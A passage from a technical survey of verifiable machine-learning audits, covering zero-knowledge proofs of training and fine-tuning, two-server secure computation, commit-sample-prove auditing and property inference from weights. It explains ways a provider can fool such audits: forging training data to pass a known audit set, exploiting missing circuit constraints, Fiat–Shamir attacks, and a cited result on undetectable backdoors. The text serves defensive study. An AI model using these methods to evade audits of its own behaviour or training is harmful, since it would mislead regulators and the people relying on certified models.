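With the new weight, the model predicts 5.1, which is closer to 5. To prove the step, the prover commits to these values and shows that all four equations hold. The next step uses w′ as its w.

A layer's inputs X and weights W are matrices, and the forward pass computes Y = XW. The backward pass uses G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, to compute XᵀG for updating the weights and GWᵀ for passing the error to the layer below. Training therefore needs three matrix products per layer, compared with one for inference. A prover can use sumcheck and lookup tables for all three, with additional tables for the derivatives of the nonlinear functions.

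The update has its own costs. AdamW, a common update rule for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square:

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Apart from small corrections, the Adam optimizer moves each weight by an amount proportional to m′/√v′, where m′ and v′ are the updated running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient. The prover therefore has to carry three numbers per weight from step to step (the weight and the two averages), and prove a square root and a division for each weight.

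Allen and colleagues point out that training is also often random, which matters for the balance claim. A lender could commit to a file with equal numbers of women and men, then fill nearly every batch with men's records. The count and every update would be correct, but the model would have learned mostly from data on men. A useful proof therefore has to cover how the prover draws its batches.

Each training step must also start from the weights that the previous step produced. Recursion lets a verifier check a single proof instead of a separate proof for each of 10,000 steps. The prover replaces two proofs with one by proving that a verifier would accept both. Merging proofs in pairs this way reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds.

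### Logistic regression, trees and deep networks

A zero-knowledge proof of training, which Garg and colleagues formulated in 2023, shows that a committed model came from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) states the soundness condition that a prover who produces a valid proof must "know" a dataset and a model that the algorithm derives from it. This definition does not require the dataset's records to be genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies claims relative to a committed dataset, explicitly excludes attacks with a forged dataset from its threat model.

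According to Liang and colleagues, the early practical protocols were largely limited to simple models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Logistic regression has only one layer, so training it doesn't require passing errors back through a network. This limit isn't a problem for every prover, since many lenders use logistic regression for credit scoring.

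Decision trees don't need a backward pass either. A tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 40, and training means choosing the questions. Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, proves that the trainer built a tree under a fairness constraint, and keeps the tree and the data hidden. *ZKBoost* presents a proof of training for XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is popular for tables of data such as ages and incomes, so a lender may find such a proof more useful than one for neural networks.

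Proofs for deep networks take much longer. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Ten thousand steps is not an unusually long run. Duddu and colleagues train their census classifier with 64 records per batch and 100 passes through the data, which would mean 50,000 steps for a file of 32,000 records, although each step is far smaller than one of VGG-11's. A prover who has stored the weights after each step can prove many steps in parallel on more machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

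Some properties can be proved only by proving how the model was trained. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any single record can influence the model. The trainer caps each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. No test of the finished model can confirm the guarantee, because it also concerns the models that the same procedure would have produced from slightly different data. The proof has to cover the noise as well, since a trainer who could choose the noise could pick values that have little effect. Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system also by Shamsabadi and colleagues, proves such training. According to Liang and colleagues, it takes around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. That could be acceptable for a hospital that has to publish one model a year, but it is too slow for a company that retrains every night.

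ZkAudit, another system from 2024, reuses one training proof for many audits. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the provider first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that these commitments resulted from training. Auditors can later request the value of any function of the committed dataset and weights, and the provider returns it with a proof. The lender would prove its training once. A regulator could then ask for the share of women in the dataset and a bank for the share of applicants under 30, and the lender would only have to prove a count for each answer.

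A claim can also involve someone else's data. Suppose a bank has authorized the lender to use certain customer records and wants to know whether the lender used them. An ordinary proof of training can't show this, because the lender's dataset stays hidden. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, proposes a protocol for three parties. The bank commits to the records it has authorized and publishes the commitment on a public ledger. The lender commits to its own dataset and supplies a proof after training. An auditor can then use the proof and both commitments to check that the training was correct and determine how the two datasets overlap, without seeing any records.

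### Proofs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually takes fewer steps than training from scratch, and it can leave most of the weights unchanged. A popular method called LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, called adapters. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so the adapters have 65,536 weights, one for every 256 frozen ones. Only the adapters need updates and running averages. But the forward pass still goes through all the frozen weights, and the backward pass has to go through most of them to reach the adapters in the lower layers.

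Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove that the forward pass, backward pass and update of LoRA fine-tuning were computed correctly, for models with up to 13 billion weights. They extend the lookup method of zkLLM, which covers only inference, to the gradients of softmax and other nonlinear functions. The proof hides the weights and the training data. A customer who pays an outside platform for fine-tuning could also use it to check that the platform did the work correctly.

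*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that covers a complete run, from the base model to the released one. Before training, the prover publishes a hash of the base model, a hash of the rules and settings for the run, and a commitment to the dataset. To make the dataset commitment, the prover builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs until a single value remains. To show that a record belongs to the dataset, the prover supplies one neighbouring hash per level of the tree, or 18 hashes for a dataset of 200,000 records.

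The protocol offers two ways to control the batches. With a public random seed, the verifier can recompute which records went into each batch. If that would reveal too much, the prover keeps the selection secret and proves that every record came from the committed dataset and that no group exceeded its quota. For the balance claim, limiting women and men to half the records each would force an even split. Each step proof links a hash of the weights before the step to a hash of the weights after it, so the prover can't skip or repeat steps. The proof failed when Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate or one of AdamW's constants during a run.

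The table gives their proving times and what these amount to over 1,000 steps.

| Setting | Time per step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 4, 2,048 tokens | 12.2 s | 3.4 h |
| Rank 8, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s | 4.7 h |
| Rank 8, 2,048 tokens, secret batches | 17.9 s | 5.0 h |
| Rank 16, 2,048 tokens | 31.2 s | 8.7 h |
| Rank 8, 4,096 tokens | 40.0 s | 11.1 h |

Merging the proofs for 10,000 training steps takes another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds. The rounding and approximations needed for the proof raise the model's perplexity by 2.2% at rank 8 and 2.9% at rank 16. The larger of the two main training sets has 200,000 pairs of instructions and answers, so a single pass with 64 pairs per batch takes 3,125 steps. Proving those steps would take about 15 hours at rank 8 and 27 hours at rank 16.

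These times aren't a reliable basis for planning. Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model or state its size, and their formula for the size of the computation has no term for the frozen weights. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a forward pass alone takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU, over only 512 tokens, in models with little more than a billion weights. Proving a whole training step on 2,048 tokens in 16.8 seconds, even on a server with several GPUs, suggests a much smaller model or a proof that leaves out part of the work. Akgül and colleagues also credit several papers in their bibliography to the wrong people, including the one by Duddu and colleagues.

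To allow for rounding, the protocol accepts an update within a small tolerance of the exact result. This limits the error in each step, but small deviations in the same direction could add up over thousands of steps, so a verifier should also ask for a limit on the total error.

A fine-tuning proof also takes the base model as given. In the protocol of Akgül and colleagues, the base model enters only as a hash, which identifies the starting weights but doesn't show how they were trained. Suppose the lender fine-tunes a language model to assess loan applications and proves that half the fine-tuning records were of women. The base model may have learned from billions of pages in which high earners are nearly always men, and the proof doesn't cover those pages. Similarly, a proof that fine-tuning used no medical records doesn't rule out medical records in the base model's training data.

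If the base model is public, the verifier can check the hash against the published file and read what its makers disclosed about the data. If the lender trained the base model itself, the verifier needs separate evidence about that training, because the first stage could include what the rules for the second stage exclude.

### Retraining on data split between two servers

Duddu and colleagues instead based their cryptographic attestation on secure multi-party computation. At the time, efficient zero-knowledge proofs existed for inference but not for the backward pass. They judged homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, impractical for models of realistic size. They ruled out trusted execution environments because attackers can extract secrets from them through side channels such as timing.

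Their protocol has five steps:

1. The prover splits the training data and the model's initial weights into two random-looking shares, sends one to each server, and takes no further part.
2. The servers jointly compute the property, for example the share of women, and compare it with the required value.
3. Using the same shares of the data, the servers train the model.
4. Each server sends the verifier its share of the verdict and its share of the trained weights.
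5. The verifier adds the shares. A verdict of 1 means that the data have the property.

Because steps 2 and 3 use the same shares, the prover can't swap the dataset after the count. It can still submit a different dataset from the one it used to train its original model. The servers then train a new model on balanced data, and the verdict is correct only for that model. Duddu and colleagues suggest sending both models arbitrary inputs and checking that the outputs match. The lender could also put the retrained model into service. But step 4 gives the verifier that model's weights, so a lender who wants to keep them secret would need a version of the protocol that outputs only a commitment.

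A standard method for multiplying shared numbers, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers a and b and their product c, prepared in advance and also split into shares. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, and then compute shares of

xy = c + d · b + e · a + d · e.

For x = 3, y = 4, a = 7 and b = 5, the servers reveal d = −4 and e = −1 and compute xy = 35 − 20 − 7 + 4 = 12. Neither server learns x or y, because neither knows a or b. Functions such as ReLU require comparisons, which take several rounds of messages.

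Duddu and colleagues measured running time and network traffic on two datasets. For the census data, they used a network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. For X-ray images of hands, they used a network of three small layers, attached to a pretrained image model, to estimate a patient's age group. Checking the property produced only about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic between the servers, while secure training produced 229 to 1,438 gigabytes and took 1,081 to 2,110 seconds (18 to 35 minutes). Ordinary training of such models takes about 3 to 10 seconds on one GPU, judging by the time the researchers needed to train a thousand of them.

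Network traffic may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The fastest measured run moved 874 gigabytes in 1,081 seconds, which requires a connection of about 6.5 gigabits per second. If two companies had only 1 gigabit per second between their data centres, transferring the data alone would take between half an hour and more than three hours, depending on the run. Current software also doesn't support some models. Duddu and colleagues left out a network that classifies papers by their citations because they found no suitable framework for training such networks securely.

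The servers count the actual records, so the method's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both zero if the servers follow the protocol. Duddu and colleagues still consider it too resource-intensive to use on every prover, and keep it as a backup for a less demanding check.

### Why the servers must be independent

The two servers can read the entire training file if they add their shares together. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose that different companies run the servers, and argue that data protection law forbids these companies from sharing the data with each other.

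The law offers less protection against a false verdict, which a single dishonest server can produce. If the true verdict is 0, a server can add 1 to its share, and the verifier will read 1. A regulator who adopts the protocol should therefore choose the servers itself or at least make sure that neither depends on the prover for business.

For the same reason, the prover can't act as one of the servers. It could alter both the training and the verdict, and a protocol that assumes every party follows the rules can't detect this.

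Protocols that withstand such cheating attach a secret tag to each value. The parties hold shares of a random key k that neither of them knows, and for every value x they also hold shares of k · x. To add 1 to x without being detected, a prover would also have to add k to the tag, but can only guess k. The parties have to process the tags along with the values in every operation, and Duddu and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive for training directly between prover and verifier.

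The result of a two-server run is also hard to pass on. A second bank that gets the two verdict shares from the lender can't tell whether they came from the servers or the lender made them up. Unless it trusts the same servers and accepts a signed verdict from them, it has to ask for a new run. A non-interactive zero-knowledge proof avoids these repeat runs. At the measured speeds, separate runs for 100 banks would take 30 to 59 hours and transfer 23 to 144 terabytes, so a zero-knowledge proof of the same training would be faster even if it took a full day to produce.

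## When a valid proof certifies a misleading claim

Suppose a lender proves in zero knowledge that its committed classifier got 99% of an audit set right. A bank that checks the proof can rely on that score. But the bank wants to use the classifier on new applicants, and if the lender knew the audit set before choosing the model, the score is very little evidence of how well the classifier will do on them.

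*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the two claims. Let h be the model, S the audit set and t the highest error rate the bank accepts. The proof establishes that f(h, S) = 1, meaning h is wrong on at most a fraction t of the records in S. The bank wants F(h) = 1, meaning h is wrong with probability at most t on a new record from the same population. A zero-knowledge proof's soundness covers only f, because the proved statement is about one fixed S.

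### Training data chosen to pass a known audit

Luck and colleagues tested how far apart the two claims can be by acting as a provider who knows the audit set. Such a provider can commit what they call data forging, choosing its training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but lacks the property elsewhere. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

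They trained decision trees on six public datasets, including the census data behind the lender's classifier. From each dataset, they kept 30% of the records as fresh cases and used 1,000 others (500 for the smallest dataset) as the audit set. Fairness audits failed in the same way. On three datasets, the demographic parity gap was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on fresh cases, where 1 means that one group always gets the favourable answer and the other never does. Knowing a small part of the audit set was enough to cause this kind of failure. The formal proof covers only decision trees, but preliminary experiments suggest that XGBoost and neural networks have the same weakness.

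A proof of training doesn't expose the forgery, because the provider does run the declared algorithm on the committed data. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit set don't reliably expose it either. The forged datasets regularly passed Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spread. Luck and colleagues proved that a provider can always forge a dataset that passes the t-test.

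Six of the nine published schemes they examined are at least partly exposed to the attack. Confidential-PROFITT, Confidential-DPproof and P2NIA (a 2025 scheme for fairness audits) offer no protection. Three others, including zkCNN, are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public test set, which their inventors propose or allow. OATH, FairProof and a 2022 scheme by Kang and colleagues withstand the attack, although their proofs, too, cover only the inputs that someone has checked. The cryptography in all nine may be flawless, but the exposed schemes lack a rule about who knows the audit set and when.

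### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues require any procedure for certifying F to be binding, zero-knowledge and complete, where completeness allows a small chance that an honest provider fails. They replace ordinary soundness with relaxed knowledge soundness, under which a provider whose model violates F̃, a slightly weaker version of F, fails with high probability whatever strategy it uses.

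The weaker F̃ is unavoidable, since no finite sample can reliably distinguish an error rate of 15% from one of 15.01%. The remaining risk is also much larger than in ordinary soundness. A cheating prover gets a false statement about a fixed audit set accepted with a probability of perhaps 2⁻¹²⁷, whereas an unlucky sample might let a bad model through once in a thousand audits. A certificate for F therefore has a false acceptance rate, much as an ML-based check does, but this rate follows from a theorem and holds for every model the provider could submit.

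The protocol that meets the definition has three steps:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n records at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes f on these records.

zkLLMPoT uses the same order of commitment and challenge. Once the model is fixed, each fresh record works like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability ℓ, the model's true error rate. If ℓ̂ is the error rate on the n records, Hoeffding's inequality states that

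P(|ℓ̂ − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nδ²).

The inequality holds for a model that the provider chose without knowing the records. If the provider can pick the best of K models after seeing the records, the bound becomes K times as large. A bound of 1% for a single model reaches 100% with 100 candidates, at which point it rules nothing out. A network with 12,290 eight-bit weights has 2⁹⁸³²⁰ possible settings. If the provider has to commit to a model before seeing the records, K is 1 and the original bound holds.

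Luck and colleagues prove that the protocol works with any secure commitment, any suitable zero-knowledge proof and any f that approximates F well enough. If a commitment could match only one model, the argument would be short, because a bad model would pass only if the sample happened to make it look better than it is. Most practical commitments are weaker: other matching models may exist, but nobody can feasibly find one. Luck and colleagues therefore rerun the prover with new audit sets and extract the model it uses each time. If the model stays the same, the sampling bound applies. If it changes, the prover has found two models for one commitment, which contradicts the assumption that this is infeasible.

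When checking accuracy, the auditor accepts if the sample error rate is at most t + δ, and can then conclude that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. Suppose the lender promises at least 85% accuracy, so t is 15%, and the auditor draws 10,000 records and sets δ to 2 percentage points.

| True error rate | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Up to 15% | The lender passes with a probability above 99.9% |
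| Between 15% and 19% | The lender may pass or fail |
| Above 19% | The lender fails with a probability above 99.9% |

Passing this audit certifies an accuracy of 81%, not 85%. A bank that requires 85% has to set t to 11%, and then the lender can count on passing only if its classifier is at least 89% accurate. With 40,000 records, the auditor can set δ to 1 point at the same confidence, which halves the uncertain range.

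The guarantee also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If the lender starts advertising to students next year, its new applicants will come from a different population, and the certificate will not cover them.

Differential privacy doesn't fit the protocol, because the claim is about training data that the provider chooses, and fresh audit records can't replace that data. Confidential-DPproof shows that the training algorithm ran correctly, but the privacy guarantee also depends on how much of the dataset comes from any one person. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the provider could prove that no signer appears twice. They leave an efficient version, and a proof that it stops other forgeries, to later work.

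### What fresh samples cost

To estimate an error rate within δ with a probability of at least 1 − α, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2δ²).

For a margin of 2 points at 99% confidence, this gives ln(200) / 0.0008, or 6,623 samples. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 131 seconds per sequence for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 6,623 separate proofs take about 10 days on one GPU.

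| Margin | Confidence | Fresh samples | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 99% | 1,060 | 1.6 days |
| 2 points | 99% | 6,623 | 10 days |
| 2 points | 99.9% | 9,502 | 14 days |
| 1 point | 99% | 26,492 | 40 days |

Raising the confidence level adds little work, but halving the margin quadruples it. Ten GPUs would finish the 10-day audit in a day because the sequences are independent. At FlashProve's rate of about 9 seconds per text, a single GPU would need 17 hours.

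Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the error rate, so it overstates the number of samples needed for a very good model. A model with a 2% error rate has just under a 1% chance of classifying 228 fresh records correctly. An auditor who sees no mistakes in 228 records can therefore conclude with 99% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. Proving this takes about 8 hours. This shortcut won't help the lender, because its classifier is wrong for nearly one applicant in five.

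Data may be harder to obtain than GPU time. The auditor needs 6,623 people whose true incomes it knows and whose records the lender has never seen. If the model predicted whether borrowers will repay a five-year loan, the auditor would have to wait five years for some of the true answers. Because the lender receives the records during the audit, the auditor can't reuse them to audit the lender's next model or any other company that might have obtained them.

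Luck and colleagues mention two ways around this. Secure multi-party computation could keep the audit records hidden from the provider, but it requires heavy communication between the parties. Or the auditor could keep checking the answers that customers receive, as OATH does. This works for demographic parity, which depends only on the model's answers and each person's group. Measuring accuracy also requires the true outcomes. Continuous checks also find a fault only after some customers have received wrong answers.

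The auditor should also count failed attempts. Suppose a bad model has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, and the lender may try again with a fresh sample after each failure. Over 20 attempts, the model has an 18% chance of passing at least once. To keep the total risk at 1%, the auditor would need 10,368 fresh records for each of the 20 attempts.

### Rare inputs

An average over a population can hide a complete failure on a small part of it. If 1% of applicants are over 75 and the classifier is wrong about every one of them, its accuracy falls by at most one point, which is less than the 2-point margin. A sample of 6,623 would contain about 66 such applicants, enough to estimate the error rate for their group only to within 20 points. To get the same 2-point precision for a particular group, an auditor has to draw another 6,623 records from that group.

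That works only for groups the auditor thinks of. If a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, a sample of 6,623 has a 94% chance of containing no such input, and a single wrong answer wouldn't change the verdict. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by querying the model. Certificates like FairProof's don't depend on sampling, but each covers only inputs close to a single applicant's.

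### The proved model and the served model

The certified model is a copy of the lender's trained model, rounded to integers, so if the lender serves the original, the certificate applies to it only indirectly. When two models give different answers on a share d of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most d. If the rounded copy is right for 85% of applicants and disagrees with the original on 0.5% of them, the original is right for at least 84.5%.

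The bound holds even if a dishonest lender chooses the weights to maximise the damage from rounding, but it can be very loose, because answers that rounding corrects offset those it spoils. The bank also cannot measure d directly, since it sees neither model. It would have to compare proved answers with answers from the running service, and a lender that recognises the test queries could alter the service's answers.

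Serving the integer version and proving each answer avoids the problem. The proof should also cover the steps before and after the network. A classifier's estimated probability of high income becomes a decision only when the lender applies a cut-off, and moving the cut-off from 50% to 70% can change both accuracy and fairness without changing the weights.

### Circuits with a missing constraint

A proof shows that some set of secret values satisfies a list of equations and range checks, which cryptographers call a circuit. If the list is incomplete, values that don't come from the model may satisfy it too. In the rounding step, for example, the prover divides 5,550 by 100 and keeps 55. The circuit requires that 5,550 = 100q + r and that r lies between 0 and 99, so q must be 55. Without the range check, q = 40 and r = 1,550 would also pass, and a prover could continue with 0.40 where the model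 computes 0.55.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that such gaps in deployed proof systems have already let attackers forge transactions. The verifier can't detect the gap from the proof, because the proof is valid for the circuit as written.

Engineers have a strong incentive to remove checks, because every check adds to proving time. Xue and colleagues studied circuits from two widely used compilers, ezkl and zkml, which insert a full set of checks for every operation. On average, 25.5% of the constraints were redundant because the rest of the circuit already implied them, and removing them cut proving time by 33.4%.

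Removing several checks from a circuit can be unsafe even when removing any one of them is harmless. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other one and the sum, so one can be removed safely. If both are removed, x = 1,000 and y = −990 would pass. Xue and colleagues' tool records which constraints justify each removal and rejects circular justifications. It guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts exactly what the original accepted, so any constraint missing from the original will still be missing.

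The verifier therefore should not accept a circuit from the prover. It can generate the circuit itself from the agreed architecture, using a compiler that independent experts have examined, and check that the proof refers to that circuit. Computer-checked proofs like FlashProve's give more assurance if they cover not only the protocol on paper but also the equations and verification program actually in use.

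### Hashes in place of a verifier's random choices

Most systems make a proof transferable with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the prover's messages. The transformation has had flaws in both its software implementations and its theory.

The software fails when the hash leaves something out, because a prover who can compute a challenge before settling on a message can choose the message to fit the challenge. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe an error of this kind in a real verifier, which computed the protocol's last challenge incorrectly. They note that programmers often deviate from the standard transformation to gain speed. A common specification should make such errors less likely, and Orrù (2026) has drafted one for the Internet standards community in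 *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. The draft uses one object to take in every message and produce every challenge, so programmers don't have to decide each time what to hash.

The theoretical problem would remain even if the software had no bugs. Security proofs for the transformation usually treat the hash as a truly random function, but a real hash function is a short program, and the computation being proved can include that program. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this to prove false statements in a widely used type of proof system based on the GKR protocol, which applies sumcheck layer by layer. Their attack works whatever hash function the system uses. According to Peng and colleagues, many proof systems for neural networks build on sumcheck or GKR. The attack requires a computation designed for the purpose, and the blog post *How to prove false statements?* describes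 the attack as real, "albeit wildly contrived".

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the equations, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. The attack works if a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable proof before the statement is fixed. Fenzi's remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program. The system is then provably as sound as it would be without the program. Compilers for machine learning also generate equations from a description of a model, so a verifier should ask whether the equations or the description goes into the hash.

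*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proposes a more general repair. The prover hashes its messages to obtain a puzzle, solves the puzzle, and then hashes the messages together with the solution to obtain the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the computation the prover wants to prove, so that computation can't reproduce the challenge. The verifier only checks the solution, which is quick. Arnon and Yogev prove this secure in an idealised model in which the ordinary transformation fails, but only for protocols with three messages. Sumcheck usually takes many more, so their proof doesn't yet cover the systems that most concern the lender.

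*Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) shows how to do without an idealised hash in Silvio Micali's classic hash-based construction. It instead assumes that learning with errors, a problem about lattices, is hard, and uses a special type of commitment.

The published attacks need an unusual computation, which is harder to include if the verifier fixes the architecture. This defence is incomplete because a large enough network with suitable weights can compute a hash function. A regulator can avoid the issue by sending its own random challenges. Commit-sample-prove already requires the two sides to interact, since the regulator must supply the records after the commitment. However, the exchange convinces only the regulator. A bank that receives a non-interactive proof instead also needs evidence that the commitment came before the audit set, such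 as a dated entry in a public register.

### If a hardness assumption fails

The soundness of zkLLMPoT has a part that no discovery in mathematics can undermine and a part that one could. In the calculation by Liang and colleagues, the statistical errors, such as the chance that a false polynomial agrees with the true one at a random point, add up to less than 2⁻²⁰⁹. The rest depends on the commitments, which use points on an elliptic curve. A Pedersen commitment to a weight w has the form

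C = w·G + r·H,

where G and H are public points and r is random. Some number s satisfies H = s·G, and finding it is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible on a suitable curve. Since C = (w + s·r)·G, someone who knew that s was 5 could open the same commitment as w = 3 with r = 2 or as w = 8 with r = 1, because both add up to 13. The commitment would no longer be binding. It would still hide the weight, because every possible w has an r that gives the same C.

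A break would therefore let provers forge new certificates, but the Pedersen commitments in old ones would not reveal the weights. If the regulator checked a proof in 2026, when the lender couldn't have computed s, the proved statement is still true. A file that appears after the break with a 2026 date is not evidence, because the lender could have forged and backdated it. The serving claim fails even for a genuine old certificate, because the lender could now open the old commitment to different weights and prove its customers' answers with those.

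On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithm, so a verifier can't tell from the statement whether the discrete logarithm problem on zkLLMPoT's curve is affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". This matters for old certificates because somebody else may have found the weaknesses before the announcement and kept quiet.

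According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. But those standards cover encryption and signatures, so they can't replace the lender's zero-knowledge proof. The lender would need a proof system that rests on other assumptions, such as one that uses only hash functions. Newer assumptions can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any production system.

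A lender that wants to switch commitment schemes should do so while its old commitment is still binding. It can then commit to the same weights under the new scheme and prove that both commitments contain the same model, so the audit result still applies. If the old scheme has already been broken, that proof would be worthless, and the auditor would have to repeat the audit with 6,623 new applicants.

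## Inferring training-data properties from a model's weights

Duddu and colleagues first check provers using property inference on the finished model's weights. This takes much less computation than their two-server protocol, which they use only for provers who fail the check. For the check, the prover has to let the verifier see the weights (white-box access), but doesn't have to prove a computation or share any records.

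Property inference began as a privacy attack. An attacker could, for example, learn from a company's customer-service model that most of its customers have low incomes. An attacker benefits from any inference that is more accurate than guessing, but a verifier has to accept or reject each prover, so it needs much lower error rates.

### How weights come to reflect the training data

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) defines property inference as a game between a trainer and an adversary. Both know a population D and two ways of resampling it, G₀ and G₁. For the lender, G₀(D) could be the census population with 50% women and G₁(D) the same population with 20%.

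1. The trainer picks b = 0 or b = 1 at random.
2. It draws a training set from the population G_b(D).
3. It trains a model on this set and gives the model to the adversary.
4. The adversary guesses b.

The adversary's advantage is

|P(guess is 1 | b = 1) − P(guess is 1 | b = 0)|,

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an adversary that is always right. Resampling changes how many women there are, but the women keep the same mix of ages, education and incomes. Whatever the adversary detects should therefore come from the share of women.

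In earlier experiments, the training sets also differed in ways other than the property being inferred. A 2018 method by Ganju and colleagues was 97% accurate at distinguishing models trained on census data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result. They then gave all training sets the same size and share of high earners, and used separate records for the adversary and the trainer. Accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

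The share of each group in the training data is likely to leave only a faint signal in a classifier's weights. A classifier learns how likely each answer is for a given input, and this doesn't depend on how common the input is. If 30% of women of a certain age and education earn more than $50,000, that holds whether the file has 20% women or 80%. An ideal classifier that takes sex as an input would be the same for both files. Real classifiers have few neurons and limited data, so they may fit the larger group a little better, which would leave a trace in the weights.

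A training file with no women at all is much easier to recognise. If one column holds 1 for women and 0 for men, that column is always 0 in this file. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights attached to the column keep their random starting values.

Models trained to estimate a patient's age from hand X-rays reveal the share of girls in their training data far more clearly than census models reveal the share of women. Suri and Evans can't explain why. Part of the reason may be that girls' bones mature earlier, so the same X-ray suggests a younger age for a girl than for a boy. A model that isn't told the patient's sex does best by shifting its estimates towards the age that fits whichever sex is more common in its training data.

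To compare such cases, Suri and Evans convert the precision of an estimate into a number of records. If α is the true share and ω the average squared error of the estimate, then

n = α(1 − α) / ω

is the number of randomly drawn training records that would give an equally good estimate. For X-ray models, n averages 269. For census models it is 8.8 for sex and 6.0 for race, so someone who has the weights of a census model knows the share of women about as well as someone who has seen nine random records.

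The trace is often strongest in the first layer. Layers near the input tend to learn general patterns, and later layers discard whatever the task doesn't need. On the X-ray data, with 20 example models, an adversary that used only first-layer weights beat one that used all layers, which needed hundreds of models to catch up. But in a quick test by Suri and Evans, the third layer was the most informative for models trained on a citation graph.

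### Shadow models and the attestation classifier

Duddu and colleagues turn the attack into a check that the verifier prepares in advance:

1. The verifier takes its own data from the same population as the prover's and draws many training sets from it, with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% women.
2. It trains models on these sets. These are called shadow models, because they imitate the models that provers might submit.
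3. It trains an attestation classifier on the shadow models' first-layer weights, to separate models whose data had the required share from all others.
4. The prover hands over its model, and the classifier scores the first-layer weights.
5. The verifier accepts if the score is above a threshold.

The third step is harder than the original attack, which only has to choose between two known shares. The classifier also has to handle reordered neurons, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. The 32 neurons in the first layer of the census model can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. Duddu and colleagues therefore use a classifier that applies the same function to each neuron's weights and adds up the results, since the order doesn't affect the sum.

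Two of the four experiments use the census data, with the share of women and the share of white people as the properties. The third uses the hand X-rays. The fourth uses the network that classifies papers by their citations, and the property is the average number of citation links per paper.

Recognising a single value, such as exactly 50% women, was too unreliable for many values, so Duddu and colleagues widened most claims by one step in each direction. A claim of "about 50%" covers training sets with 40%, 50% or 60% women. The table shows how many compliant models pass at a threshold that 5% of non-compliant models also pass.

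| Training data | Property | Claims at the ends of the range | Claim of 40–60% | Hardest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Share of female patients | 95–96% | 53% | 39% (for a share of 50–70%) |
| Citation graph | Links per paper | 100% | – | 24% (for 10–12 links) |
| Census | Share of women | 100% | 13% | 12% (for 30–50% and for 60–80%) |
| Census | Share of white people | 100% | 10% | 5% (for 60–80%) |

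For the hardest claim in the last row, compliant and non-compliant models pass equally often, so the test cannot distinguish them at this threshold.

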